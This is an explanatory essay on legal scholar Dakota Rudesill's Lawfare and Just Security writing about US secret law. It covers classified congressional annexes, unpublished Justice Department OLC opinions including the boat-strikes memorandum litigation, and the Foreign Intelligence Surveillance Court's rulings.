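# Dakota Rudesill's Lawfare and Just Security essays on secret law and oversight

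## What does Rudesill mean by secret law?

The American legal scholar Dakota Rudesill uses the term "secret law" to mean binding law that the government has not published. Most government secrets are facts, such as an informant's name or a missile's range, but secret laws are rules. He argues that all three branches of the US federal government, including Congress, make secret law, and that if the country continues to tolerate it, the country should govern it under common rules.

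Rudesill teaches law at Ohio State University and has worked in all three branches of the federal government. He analyzed defense and intelligence budgets for the Senate Budget Committee from 2001 to 2003, clerked for the chief judge of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and then spent a year as a special assistant in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. A Senate committee consulted him in 2017 and 2020 about legislation to manage secret law.

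### The essays

Rudesill made the case in full in "Coming to Terms with Secret Law", a 2015 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. His short essays condense and extend that article. Three appeared in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. *Classified Legislation* (May 2016) summarizes his study of the secret law that Congress writes, and *Tracking Congress's Library of Secret Law* (June 2017) updates the figures. "Trump's Secret Order on Pulling the Cyber Trigger" followed in August 2018, the month President Trump rescinded PPD-20, a directive on cyberattacks. CyberScoop reported then that it was unclear what had replaced the directive.

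Just Security, a similar publication, ran Rudesill's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law* in two parts on July 20 and 22, 2016, and his *Congress Must Heed Koh's Call to Surface Secret Law* in January 2025. In the 2025 piece, part of a symposium on a book by the law professor Harold Koh, Rudesill agrees with Koh that Congress should make the Justice Department publish its legal opinions. Rudesill's page on Just Security also lists articles on nuclear restraint and on keeping politics out of security clearances and the military out of a disputed election.

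As of July 2026, Just Security had added nothing newer to that list, but Rudesill has kept working on the subject. His curriculum vitae, hosted by the Mershon Center (2025), Ohio State's institute for international security, includes an unfinished update of his congressional count. In March 2026 he discussed secret law and the Iran war on public radio, according to the Mershon Center's *Rudesill on NPR* (2026).

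The technologies in the essays are bulk surveillance, missile-armed drones, missile programs and cyber weapons. The 2016 and 2017 Lawfare essays and the Just Security essays on secret law do not mention artificial intelligence, nor does any title on Rudesill's publication list.

### The definition

Since 2016, Rudesill has consistently defined secret law as "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished." He usually puts a disclaimer before the definition. He concedes that the phrase sounds Kafkaesque but says he does "not mean to suggest anything nefarious" by it, and he expresses great regard for the officials who draft secret law and for the security concerns that drive them.

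Rudesill counts a document as secret law only if it binds someone. The defense authorization act for 2014 contained a sentence stating that a classified annex "addressed" military support for certain intelligence operations. Rudesill left that sentence out of his count because an annex can address a topic without obliging anyone to do anything, though he thought there were good arguments for including it.

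The document also has to be unpublished, but it doesn't have to be classified. An unclassified Justice Department opinion counts as secret law if the department never released it. In an early notice of the 2015 article, the Federation of American Scientists quoted the phrase "withheld from the public" where the essays use "unpublished". The earlier wording seems to require that someone decided to hold the document back, while the later wording also covers rules that nobody got around to publishing.

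Nor is the term peculiar to him. Rudesill credits the work of Elizabeth Goitein and Ashley Deeks, and Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, proposed a general statute to limit the practice, along with a rule that courts should adopt against it. (The two projects are not wholly separate: Manes thanks Rudesill for comments on his drafts.)

### Three branches

Rudesill explains fairly sympathetically why secret law exists. Officials run programs that they believe must stay hidden, and they also want law to govern those programs. Publishing a rule that describes such a program in any detail would reveal the program, so each branch has separately turned to secret law.

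Congress puts its secret rules in classified annexes to the annual intelligence and defense bills, and writes a sentence into the public statute that gives the annex legal force. The defense authorization act for 2016, for example, required the Pentagon to follow classified instructions about air and missile defenses in Eastern Europe, which almost nobody can read. Rudesill counted 124 provisions over 36 years that one could reasonably read as having this kind of effect. He finds it ironic that Congress took up the practice in the late 1970s to control the intelligence agencies more closely, after investigations exposed their abuses.

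The best-known examples in the executive branch are opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose reading of the law other agencies treat as binding. Rudesill also includes classified annexes to executive orders, agency rules and manuals, and presidential directives. According to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*, a presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. It stays in force under a new president unless someone replaces it, but no law requires the White House to publish it.

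A current example is OLC's memorandum on the US military's lethal strikes since September 2025 against boats it suspects of carrying drugs. Engelmayer (2026), the judge in a suit for the memorandum's release, recounted in *Opinion & Order* that OLC issued it on September 5, 2025, three days after the first strikes, and that the government has not published it.

Rudesill left partly open whether such a memorandum is law or only a lawyer's advice. In the second part of his 2016 Just Security essay, he asked for more research on when an unpublished executive document becomes "sufficiently law-like" to fall under his rules. The court in the boat-strikes suit gave one answer in September 2026, when it found that the Defense Department had treated the memorandum as its "effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". The ACLU, a plaintiff in the case, quotes the ruling in *Court Rejects Bulk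 of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The finding is close to Rudesill's own test, but the judge looked at how an agency had behaved, while Rudesill looked at the wording of the 2014 annex.

The judicial example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which reviews government applications for national security surveillance. At first it issued short secret warrants, much like the sealed warrants in ordinary criminal cases. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, it also began writing long opinions on what statutes and the Constitution allow, including a line of rulings that let the National Security Agency collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Rudesill calls this body of opinions "classified common law".

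Rudesill describes secret law as a "limited" exception to the norm that law is public. He can support that word for Congress by counting the references in the statute books. He has much less evidence for the executive branch. In the first Just Security part, he writes that Congress, the courts and the public don't know the total number and reach of secret directives, opinions and agency rules. If so, nobody outside the executive branch can know that the exception is small, and "limited" is best read as a description of what has come to light so far.

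### Deep and shallow secrecy

Rudesill relies on the distinction between deep and shallow secrets that Pozen (2010) drew in *Deep Secrecy*. A secret is deep when a small group of officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. It is shallow when members of the public know that the government is keeping a particular thing from them but don't know its contents. Pozen treats these as the ends of a scale, and a secret's place on it depends on how many people know of it, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

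Rudesill applies the distinction between shallow and deep secrets to law. A classified annex is a shallow secret because the statute refers to it, while a presidential order that no outsider has heard of is a deep one. Deep secrets concern him far more, since voters cannot object to a rule, or ask their representatives to read it, if they don't know it exists.

Rudesill argues that only the executive branch can make deeply secret law. Congress and the FISC write secret law mainly to control executive agencies, so they have to show it to those agencies. Congress also leaves public traces in the text of its statutes, and since 2015 the USA Freedom Act has required the government to release the FISC's new legal interpretations in full, in redacted form or as a summary. The executive branch can write a rule for itself and have its own personnel carry it out, without depending on anyone else.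 It has to tell Congress about these rules in only a few situations, such as when it explains the legal basis of intelligence activities. A president can also change or cancel such a rule at any time without notice.

This holds up well for Congress. It is weaker for the court than Rudesill makes it sound, because the public notice comes from a 2015 statute that was barely a year old when he wrote. The public learned of the phone-records rulings in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency. The court had to report its opinions to Congress, so the rulings were not hidden from every outsider, but to ordinary citizens they had been about as secret as a law can be. If Congress repealed the 2015 requirement, the court's rulings could become that secret again. Only the executive branch seems able to keep a law from both of the other branches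 at once.

The boat-strikes memorandum moved along Pozen's scale within a few weeks. In October 2025, about a month after OLC issued it, Attorney General Pam Bondi refused to tell a Senate committee whether any such guidance existed. The ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* (2025) records that a nominee for Army general counsel acknowledged that it did, in a different hearing on the same day. In mid-November the administration let members of Congress and their staffs read it. The secret became shallow because a nominee answered a question, so the country learned of a new legal authority for killing people rather haphazardly.

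### Why law differs from fact

Snowden's leaks included classified law. The State Department cables that Chelsea Manning, then a soldier, had leaked a few years earlier were mostly reports of what diplomats had seen and heard. Agencies and courts usually treat classified law and classified reports alike. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, exempts classified documents as a group, and officials seldom check whether any of them contain rules.

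Rudesill thinks a republic can tolerate more secrecy about facts than about law. His reason is that a law can oblige people, empower officials and govern conduct, while a piece of information, such as what Putin had for breakfast (his example), can do none of this by itself. In a democracy, the public is also supposed to decide what rules it lives under and what its government may do, and it cannot exercise that right over rules it has never seen. Secret law therefore takes away part of the public's authority, whereas secret facts leave it less well informed.

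Some philosophers go further and hold that an unpublished law is not law at all. Rudesill reports this view without adopting it. He also describes a more permissive view, that a secret law can be legitimate if it would survive public scrutiny once revealed, the public knows of it and consents to its existence, and publishing the details would defeat its purpose. One of his examples, unrelated to spying, is the date on which price controls take effect. If the government announced it in advance, sellers would raise their prices the day before.

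Rudesill also argues from history that the American constitutional tradition has come to accept enormous secrecy about military plans, diplomacy and intelligence, but only a little secret law. This is a reasonable reading of the public record, but it has the same problem as the word "limited", because the public record would look much the same whether there were many secret laws or few. His argument from self-government is stronger because it does not depend on how much secret law exists.

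The price-control case also points to a practical problem, because the effective date that has to stay secret is itself a term of the law. If many secret laws are like that, separating law from fact will not help much. Rudesill raises this objection himself in the second Just Security part, where he assembles a defense of secret law because he thinks no one has yet offered a complete one. According to this defense, law is most useful when it engages closely with the facts, so in a good secret opinion the two are "too tightly woven together" for a censor to black out one and publish the other. An opinion on whether a surveillance method is legal has to describe the method, and a reader who knows which legal questions came up can infer a good deal about it. Opponents of the 2015 publication requirement for the FISC made similar arguments.

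An earlier release, however, is good evidence that legal analysis can be separated from classified material. In 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, forced the government to publish redacted OLC memoranda on targeted killings, one of the most sensitive subjects. The case is weaker evidence that courts will insist on such separation, because the judges acted after officials had publicly defended the legality of the killings, and held that the government had thereby given up its claim to keep the analysis secret.

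Rudesill notes that the FISC now writes its opinions so that the government can more easily withhold the facts and publish the reasoning. This suggests that judges had mixed the two partly out of habit, though probably not entirely. In his 2025 Just Security essay, he proposes that the executive branch publish each new binding interpretation in full, with sensitive facts such as intelligence sources and weapons capabilities removed, or else as an unclassified summary. The summary is for documents whose reasoning cannot be separated from the secret facts, but in 2016 he complained that the same option in the FISC's rules lets legal analysis stay hidden.

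A government can also withhold an opinion for reasons largely unrelated to the facts in it. An analysis in Just Security noted that the Trump administration released OLC's memorandum on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, almost immediately but kept withholding the one on the boat strikes. In the suit over the boat-strikes memorandum, Engelmayer held that the privilege for presidential communications may protect the entire document, including its legal reasoning, unless the government has waived the privilege by sharing the document too widely. As of November 18, 2026, the docket in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* showed the two sides still contesting the matter and listed no release of the memorandum.

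## How does Congress write law in classified documents, and how often?

Outsiders can study Congress's secret law more easily than the executive branch's, because part of the mechanism appears in published statutes. Each year Congress takes up three large national security bills. The Intelligence Authorization Act limits the spy agencies' money and staff, the National Defense Authorization Act does something similar for the military, and the Department of Defense Appropriations Act funds the military. All three bills come with classified addenda, which committees have called annexes, schedules, appendices, supplements and reports. Rudesill writes that, judging from the public record, the addenda contain tables of budgets and staff numbers, along with explanations and instructions about particular programs.

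The committees keep these documents in secure rooms where members of Congress may read them, but few do. The annex to the latest intelligence act also went to the president and to the appropriations committees of both chambers, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Citizens cannot sue for a copy because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. As of 2016, nobody had published an addendum, even in redacted form, and Rudesill did not know whether a typical one ran to two pages or 200.

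### From a classified document to a law

An addendum is not law by itself. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text and then present it to the president for signature, and the addendum is not part of that text. Congress shares the addendum with the president, but the president signs only the bill.

Congress gets around this with an incorporation provision, a sentence in the bill that gives legal force to all or part of the addendum. In the intelligence acts, this is usually Section 102. The intelligence committees draw up a classified Schedule of Authorizations, a set of tables inside the larger annex, and write in Section 102 that the authorized amounts "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations". After both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, an agency official who wants to know the legal limit for a program finds only a reference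 in the public act and has to look up the figure in the classified tables.

The practice continues, at least in the intelligence acts. Congress folded the fiscal year 2026 intelligence act into U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 102 became Section 6102 but kept the same function. The negotiators wrote in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* that the classified schedule "has the status of law". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) again had a Section 102 headed "Classified Schedule of Authorizations" when the committee reported it on May 20, 2026.

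Some defense acts have gone much further. The authorization acts from 1991 to 2002 and the appropriations acts from 1991 to 1995 incorporated their entire classified addenda. More recent defense acts have given legal force to the budget levels in the addenda, and Congress has added separate provisions that make individual classified instructions binding.

Rudesill calls this method "inherently problematic" in legal terms and writes that incorporation provisions "purport" to give the addenda the force of law, but he does not claim that the method is invalid. Legislatures often adopt outside documents by reference, such as technical standards, but the people who have to follow a technical standard, and their critics, can normally obtain it.

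### Why Congress started

Congress seems to have written no classified legislation until the 1970s, apart from a brief experiment with secret statutes around the War of 1812. Instead, it passed vaguely worded public statutes, and the appropriations committees explained in sealed letters how much of the money was for each secret program. This arrangement depended heavily on trust. In the mid-1970s, investigations led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and many observers concluded that Congress had trusted the agencies too much.

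Congress then wanted to regulate secret programs in detail without revealing them, and classified addenda let it do so. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote its first in 1977. In its public report that year, the committee told the agencies to "comply fully with the guidelines and limitations contained therein", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in 2015.

A reform meant to curb abuses of secret power created a body of law that the public cannot read. The public did not lose much, since it had not seen the sealed letters either, and it can now learn from the statutes that the schedules exist.

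### What Rudesill counted

For his 2015 study, Rudesill searched the published statutes and committee reports of the 95th to the 113th Congress (1977 to 2015) for provisions that one could reasonably read as giving legal force to a classified addendum. When the wording was doubtful, he leaned towards leaving a provision out.

The 124 provisions Rudesill found are spread over 68 public laws. They refer to 94 addenda, according to his *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* (2016). About half of the provisions incorporate all or part of an addendum. Many of the others set conditions on money or staff, or require a particular program to follow classified instructions. He also found that 45 of the final reports on these bills mentioned incorporation.

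Congress has written many more classified addenda than it has turned into law. Rudesill counted at least 271 reports with classified addenda since 1977, nearly three times the 94. Much of the difference probably arises because House and Senate committees write their own reports on earlier versions of a bill, before the two chambers agree on a final text.

Six presidents and 37 congressional majorities, from both parties, took part in the practice through 2015. Typically, less than two percent of the laws enacted in a session create secret law. That percentage is not a very good measure of importance, because an act that funds every spy agency counts the same as one that renames a post office.

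The count is good evidence that the practice is regular and long-standing. It can't show how much secret law there is, because one provision may give force to a single instruction or to a whole annex. Rudesill lists other things the public record does not reveal, including how many rules the addenda contain, how long those rules stay in force, and whether they refer to secret law from the other branches.

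### Is Congress doing it more often?

Rudesill thinks so. His 2017 update gives these figures for the acts that create secret law and the provisions in them:

| Period | Acts | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical two-year Congress, late 1970s to mid-2000s | 2 to 4 | 4 to 7 |
| 112th and 113th Congresses (2011–15), "taken together" | 7 | 19 |
| 114th Congress (2015–17) | 4 | 10 |
| Two delayed acts, passed in May 2017 | 2 | 4 |

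The figures for 2011–15 seem to conflict with his 2016 essay, where he writes that Congress produced more of these provisions in those years than in the first eight Congresses to use the practice, from 1977 to 1992. At four to seven provisions each, those eight Congresses would have produced 32 to 56, far more than the 19 for 2011–15.

Most likely, 19 is the number for a single Congress and "taken together" is a slip. Rudesill describes the ten provisions of the 114th Congress as a decline, but ten would not be a decline if the two previous Congresses had averaged nine and a half. He also describes seven acts as equal to the previous peak, but seven acts over two Congresses would have been an ordinary number. If each of the two Congresses wrote about 19 provisions, the total for 2011–15 would be about 38. Eight Congresses at the low end of the usual range would have produced fewer than that,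 so the 2016 comparison could be right. Roughly three in ten of all the provisions in the study would then date from its last four years.

On this reading, the pace had slowed by 2017. Rudesill blames the drop to ten mainly on the two acts that Congress failed to finish on time, and adds their four provisions back in. The resulting 14 is still twice the top of the old range, so he is right that the pace remained historically high, but it is well below 19. The adjustment may also overstate the later Congress's total. Three annual bills make six in two years, so a Congress that passed seven had probably inherited at least one late bill, and a fair comparison would correct for that too.

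Rudesill offers two explanations for the rise but calls them only theories. One is that growing distrust in Washington makes laws harder to pass and makes Congress keener to keep the executive branch "on a short leash" in the few that do pass. The other is that Congress has been writing narrower provisions, so it needs more of them to achieve the same effect.

The latter would change what the trend means. In the 1990s a single sentence could turn an entire defense annex into law, and Rudesill would have counted it as one provision. If Congress later replaced such sentences with several narrow ones, his count would rise even if the amount of secret law fell. The dates are consistent with this, since the last sweeping provision was in the defense authorization act for 2002 and the sharp rise came about a decade later. The distrust theory is harder to test. In June 2017 Rudesill wondered whether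 the trend would continue now that one party controlled both Congress and the White House. He noted that the two draft bills released so far that week contained the usual provisions on classified budget tables. But Congress includes those nearly every year, so they are little evidence of whether distrust drives the rest.

War may also be part of the explanation. In the Washington Examiner's *Secret congressional laws are getting out of control, critics say*, Rudesill connects higher rates of secret lawmaking with armed conflict, particularly the 1991 Gulf War and the war on terrorism. That fits the brief spikes he found around September 11 and the two Iraq wars, but it doesn't obviously explain why 2011–15 exceeded them.

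### What the addenda contain

Congress uses the addenda to make policy as well as to allocate money. Rudesill rejects the view, held by many people who know of the addenda, that they are "just a pile of budget numbers". Money is a large part of them. At the height of the Iraq war, one provision set aside $4.8 billion for classified programs described in an annex. But in the public text of the defense appropriations act for 2004, Congress also shut down Total Information Awareness, a controversial Pentagon project to search for terrorists by mining data on Americans. The same act provided for a replacement, a "counter-terrorism foreign intelligence program". Its description was in the classified annex, so readers of the public act could not learn what the new program would do.

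Another example is Section 8121 of the defense appropriations act for 2016. It required the Pentagon to notify Congress, as a classified addendum directed, before spending money on "foreign forces, irregular forces, groups, or individuals". Rudesill infers that the section was about proxy forces, meaning foreign fighters whom the United States supports. This secret text restrained the executive branch, as the reformers of the 1970s intended.

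Sometimes only a name appears in the public record. The unclassified budget tables for 2017 showed money moving into or out of the classified tables for an apparent Army research project called TRACTOR HIKE, and Rudesill says he has no idea what it is.

A few details have come out through the press and the committees themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Senator Dianne Feinstein put a classified amendment into a spending bill to discourage the Obama administration from moving the CIA's drone program to the Pentagon. The Senate Intelligence Committee has disclosed that recent annexes required five intelligence agencies to plan for shared information technology, and the Director of National Intelligence to produce a plan for managing personnel. These examples show that the addenda contain policy, but not that every instruction in them is legally binding.

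### How much of an annex is law?

Steven Aftergood and Robert Litt disagreed in May 2015 about whether the classified annexes to intelligence bills are secret law. Aftergood, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter on government secrecy, had argued that the annexes appeared to be secret law "in a strict sense" because they set up programs and imposed requirements and prohibitions on agencies without public notice. His main evidence was the Senate committee's 1977 report, in which the committee stated that it intended its classified report to "have the force of a Senate authorization bill".

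Litt, the general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and thus the intelligence community's top lawyer, replied in a letter that Aftergood printed in a Federation of American Scientists publication. Litt pointed out that Section 102 gives legal force only to the schedule of authorizations. He argued that the rest of the annex is ordinary committee report language, which agencies would normally follow out of respect for Congress but which does not bind them legally. Aftergood accepted the correction.

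Litt was right about the intelligence acts. A committee cannot make law by declaring its own report binding, and the 1977 phrase means less than Aftergood thought, since a bill from the Senate alone is not law either. The 2026 explanatory statement makes much the same distinction. The negotiators gave the schedule the "status of law", but wrote that the executive branch "shall comply with" the directions in the two intelligence committees' reports. That is a strong demand, but the president did not sign the explanatory statement.

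A congressional staff member agreed with Litt on the technical point but added that it might not matter much. The staff member told Aftergood that the committees expect agencies to follow the whole annex, and agencies do, so the committees regard it as "binding in practical terms". Agencies have good reason to comply because the same committees will write next year's bill. If one judged the annexes by how agencies behave, as the court in the boat-strikes case judged the OLC memorandum, much more of their text would look like law.

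Rudesill's count mostly holds up against Litt's objection, because Rudesill counted the statutory provisions that give addenda legal force and did not assume that everything in an annex is binding. In his 2016 essay, he cites the intelligence community's top lawyer to support the claim that the schedule has legal force. Litt was also discussing only the intelligence bills, so his objection does not apply to the defense acts that incorporated entire annexes in the 1990s.

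The objection does more damage to Rudesill's case against the "pile of budget numbers", which rests partly on the detailed directions in the addenda. In the intelligence acts, Section 102 gives legal force mainly to figures for money and staff, and the detailed directions are mostly in the part that Litt says is not law. Provisions like Section 8121 are better evidence of secret law beyond budgets, because in them Congress made a specific classified instruction binding.

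### A reference that Congress removed

Congress has also deleted one of its references to a classified annex. The reference was in 10 U.S.C. § 130f, a permanent section of the US Code that Congress created in the defense authorization act for 2014. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defense committees about "sensitive military operations", which are missions to kill or capture people away from recognized battlefields. The reference concerned military support for operations under the National Security Act, the law that covers covert action. Rudesill left it out of his count because it was not clearly binding, but he thought it mattered, since a lawyer interpreting § 130f would want to know what the annex contained.

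When Congress simplified § 130f in the defense authorization act for 2017, it dropped the sentence. Rudesill praised the change for trimming the "library" of classified legislation, and used it as a precedent for his proposal that all secret law expire automatically.

The deletion is a weak precedent. By his own count, the sentence had not created any secret law, so removing it did not clearly repeal any. The deletion also doesn't show what happened to the instructions in the annex. Congress may have dropped them, moved them to a later annex or simply stopped mentioning them in public. If it only stopped mentioning them, the deletion made a shallow secret deeper, because the public could learn from the sentence in § 130f that the instructions existed.

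## Who checks the secret opinions of the Justice Department and the surveillance court?

Congress must pass a public bill to give a classified annex legal force, but the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) can make secret law with one lawyer's signature. A deputy assistant attorney general signed the memorandum on the boat strikes, and neither Congress nor a court had to approve it first.

### Why agencies follow OLC

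The attorney general advises the president and the agencies on the law, and has delegated this work to OLC. Agencies follow OLC's advice by custom, according to *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (Watzel, 2026), a sworn statement by an OLC lawyer in the suit over the boat-strikes memorandum. Presidents have strengthened the custom. Jimmy Carter made OLC the arbiter of legal disputes between agencies in 1979. Perlin (2026) told a House subcommittee, in *Testimony on Fiscal Year 2027 Appropriations* on behalf of the watchdog group CREW, that President Trump had ordered OLC's opinions to be "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". A federal court in Washington noted, in a decision that FindLaw reproduces, that OLC appears to concede that its formal written opinions are legally binding.

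Watzel correctly stresses that OLC only tells an agency what it may lawfully do, and that the agency decides whether to do it. But a permission can matter as much as an order. Three government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the boat-strikes opinion was meant to shield service members from prosecution. Once OLC has declared something legal, an agency's own lawyers also can't easily keep treating it as illegal. This constraint is probably the best way to fit a permissive opinion into Rudesill's definition, which covers only authorities that "require compliance".

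### How an opinion stays unpublished

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) posts many of its significant opinions online, but it decides whether to post each one after consulting the agency that asked for the advice. Anyone who wants to read an unposted opinion has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the department can cite several exemptions at once to withhold it.

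For the boat-strikes memorandum, it cited three exemptions. Exemption One covers properly classified documents. Exemption Three covers information that another statute protects, in this case the National Security Act. Exemption Five covers documents that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit, including those protected by traditional legal privileges. The deliberative process privilege protects advice that officials receive before a decision, the attorney-client privilege protects confidential exchanges with a lawyer, and the presidential communications privilege protects advice that the president or his close advisers ask for.

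Requests for OLC documents seldom succeed. Perlin testified that CREW had filed 17 since 2016 and had received records in response to three.

Courts have a doctrine against secret law. If an agency adopts an opinion as its "working law", meaning the rule it actually applies, the agency loses the deliberative process and attorney-client privileges for that opinion. Engelmayer applied this doctrine to the boat-strikes memorandum in September 2026, but that did not settle the case, because the doctrine does not remove the presidential privilege and White House lawyers had requested the memorandum. An administration can therefore protect an opinion fairly well by having the White House request it.

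Engelmayer ordered the government to name everyone who had seen the memorandum, to find out whether it had waived that privilege by sharing the document too widely. In October he rejected the government's argument that circulation within the executive branch could never matter. According to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), he also pointed out that a commander could follow the memorandum's guidance without having seen it, if someone had passed on the main conclusions. This gives the government an odd incentive to keep a secret opinion from the people who follow it, because the opinion is easier to keep secret when fewer of them have read it.

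The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) also advises the executive branch on how far executive privilege reaches. In August 2026 it published *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers*, which concludes that the privilege can cover confidential talks with advisers who don't work for the government. A court can reject that conclusion only after someone sues.

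### The memoranda after September 11

Rudesill draws his main warning from the presidency of George W. Bush, when OLC wrote highly classified memoranda on interrogation, detention, surveillance and the use of the military inside the United States. In his January 2025 Just Security essay, he describes a president who ordered agencies to go around statutes, on the theory that the Constitution made him supreme in such matters. OLC appointees who shared the theory, most notably John Yoo, wrote opinions that reinterpreted the law to fit. These opinions gave the agencies enough legal cover to spy on Americans and to detain and torture suspected terrorists, in violation of public statutes.

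No other branch reviewed the reasoning before the programs began. In the first part of his 2016 Just Security essay, Rudesill calls this "legal authority self-dealing", because the executive branch loosened the limits on its own power and protected its own staff from criminal liability. He accepts that the lawyers may have had honorable intentions, but he worries that any administration could do it again.

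The episode is good evidence that secrecy helps weak legal reasoning persist. According to Rudesill, all three branches rejected these interpretations after leaks exposed them. The evidence that secrecy produced the reasoning is weaker, since lawyers with such a broad view of presidential power might have reached the same conclusions in public.

### How the surveillance court read Section 215

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) provides the kind of outside check that the memoranda lacked, but it too approved a very aggressive reading of the law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the government obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. An ordinary reader would probably take this to mean records with some connection to a suspect. The Justice Department argued in secret that essentially anyone's phone records were relevant, and the court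 agreed. On that basis, the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans every day without suspecting them of anything.

The surveillance began outside the court, in Stellarwind, a program the Bush administration ran without warrants after September 11. The FISC later took over parts of it, first at the executive branch's urging and then at Congress's direction. Nothing in the published text of Section 215 indicated this, so a citizen could read the statute and misunderstand what it allowed. That is arguably worse than a reference to an annex, because a reader who sees such a reference at least knows that something is missing.

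The surveillance court had to report its classified opinions to Congress, so one branch had approved the bulk collection and another could give it some scrutiny. But the public learned what the court had allowed only when Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders in 2013, and Congress passed its reform only after that. This is a reason to doubt that sharing secret law among the branches is enough without some notice to the public.

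### What the USA FREEDOM Act left alone

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the government to publish or summarize the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's new interpretations of the law. Its sponsors promoted it as an effort to "end secret laws".

Rudesill thinks the act left most secret law untouched. Even for the FISC, a summary can leave out the legal analysis, and in 2016 he noted that opinions from before the act were coming out more slowly than new ones. The act did nothing about Congress's annexes and almost nothing about secret law in the executive branch. He gives most of the credit for recent progress there to the Knight First Amendment Institute and the Brennan Center, which have obtained documents and indexes through requests and lawsuits.

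Rudesill blames Congress's habit of legislating in response to the latest scandal. The 2013 scandal was about the surveillance court, so Congress wrote rules mainly for that court, even though the interpretation of Section 215 had come from the Justice Department. His explanation seems right, and it is the best argument for dealing with the department's Office of Legal Counsel next.

### The January 2025 essay

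In the book that prompted Rudesill's essay, Harold Koh calls secret law the area where the government "most urgently" needs more transparency, and recommends a bill, the DOJ OLC Transparency Act. Rudesill calls the bill "entirely sensible" and would support it under any president. If the branch that carries out the law can also reinterpret it in secret, Congress doesn't know which statutes it needs to fix, and voters don't know what they are voting on.

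One of Rudesill's two reasons for acting soon is the long growth of executive power through the New Deal, the Second World War, the Cold War and the recent decades of partisan gridlock. Like Koh, he thinks that presidents have been willing to act, Congress has gone along and judges have deferred. Both prefer the Supreme Court's 1952 *Youngstown* decision, under which Congress and the president share power over national security, to the broad claims of presidential supremacy that lawyers base on a 1936 case, *Curtiss-Wright*. But even if statutes bind the president, they do little good when his lawyers have secretly reinterpreted them.

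The other reason was Donald Trump's return to office that month. Rudesill cited Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election, his stated belief that the Constitution lets him do whatever he wants, and signs that he would reduce the Justice Department's independence and replace civil servants with loyalists. Rudesill also expected plans such as mass deportation with military help to raise many hard legal questions, and expected government lawyers to face pressure to answer them in the president's favor.

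Rudesill writes that no one knows what Trump's second term will hold, and that Trump's rhetoric before and during his first term often did not match what he did. Trump did not impose martial law or have the military seize voting machines after the 2020 election, though some associates urged him to. His re-election had also removed most of the criminal cases that, in Rudesill's view, drove some of his more extreme rhetoric. Secret law scandals had hurt Bush and Obama politically in their second terms, which might make a politician cautious.

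Rudesill chose the order of his reforms partly for political reasons. Congress would begin with OLC because a success there would build momentum. It would then extend the publication duty to the whole executive branch, or at least apply the rule it wrote for the FISC in 2015. Next, agencies would review their files and do the same for older opinions that are still binding. Uniform rules for all three branches would come last. He saw little Republican support for anything Trump might dislike, but argued that Republicans would be glad of the rules when a Democrat next became president.

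### The case for confidential advice

Watzel makes the opposing case in more detail than Rudesill does. Lawyers need to know all the facts, including embarrassing ones, and officials will share them only if they trust the lawyers to keep them private. If officials expect publication, they may ask for advice orally and in less detail, or not ask at all, and the government will make more decisions without good legal advice. The president also has to be able to explore options he may reject. Watzel adds that if officials lost the privilege whenever they publicly explained the legal basis for an action, they would explain less.

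Rudesill accepts much of this. He lists candid legal advice and not warning adversaries among the benefits of secrecy, and in 2016 he wrote that officials need room to develop legal theories out of public view. But he replies that secrecy about binding law does more harm than good, because it keeps the public from governing itself and the branches from correcting one another, and it lets officials hide mistakes, incompetence and corruption. His proposal to extend publication across the executive branch also answers the part of Watzel's case about exploring options, since it covers only binding interpretations, with sensitive facts removed, and drafts and rejected options could stay private.

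It doesn't address the worry that officials would stop asking for written opinions, but some evidence suggests that the worry is exaggerated. In 2004, nineteen former senior OLC officials, who knew firsthand the need for candor, recommended that OLC publish its written opinions promptly unless it had strong reasons not to. Officials today still ask OLC for advice knowing that it publishes many of its opinions, although they have a say in what it publishes.

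Watzel discloses that OLC first gave its advice on the boat strikes at a meeting several weeks before it finished the memorandum. If Congress made OLC publish its written opinions, officials could avoid this by giving advice only at meetings. A publication law would work better if it also required OLC to write down any advice that agencies rely on, which Rudesill's essay doesn't propose.

### What happened to the bill

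Senator Tammy Duckworth introduced the *DOJ OLC Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2020) in February 2020 and reintroduced it with Senator Patrick Leahy in March 2022. The 2022 version would have required the Justice Department to publish each new opinion within 48 hours and older ones by set deadlines, according to the official summary on ProPublica (2022). The bill died in the Judiciary Committee, as LegiScan's *DOJ OLC Transparency Act* (2022) records. No member of Congress appears to have reintroduced it in 2025 or 2026.

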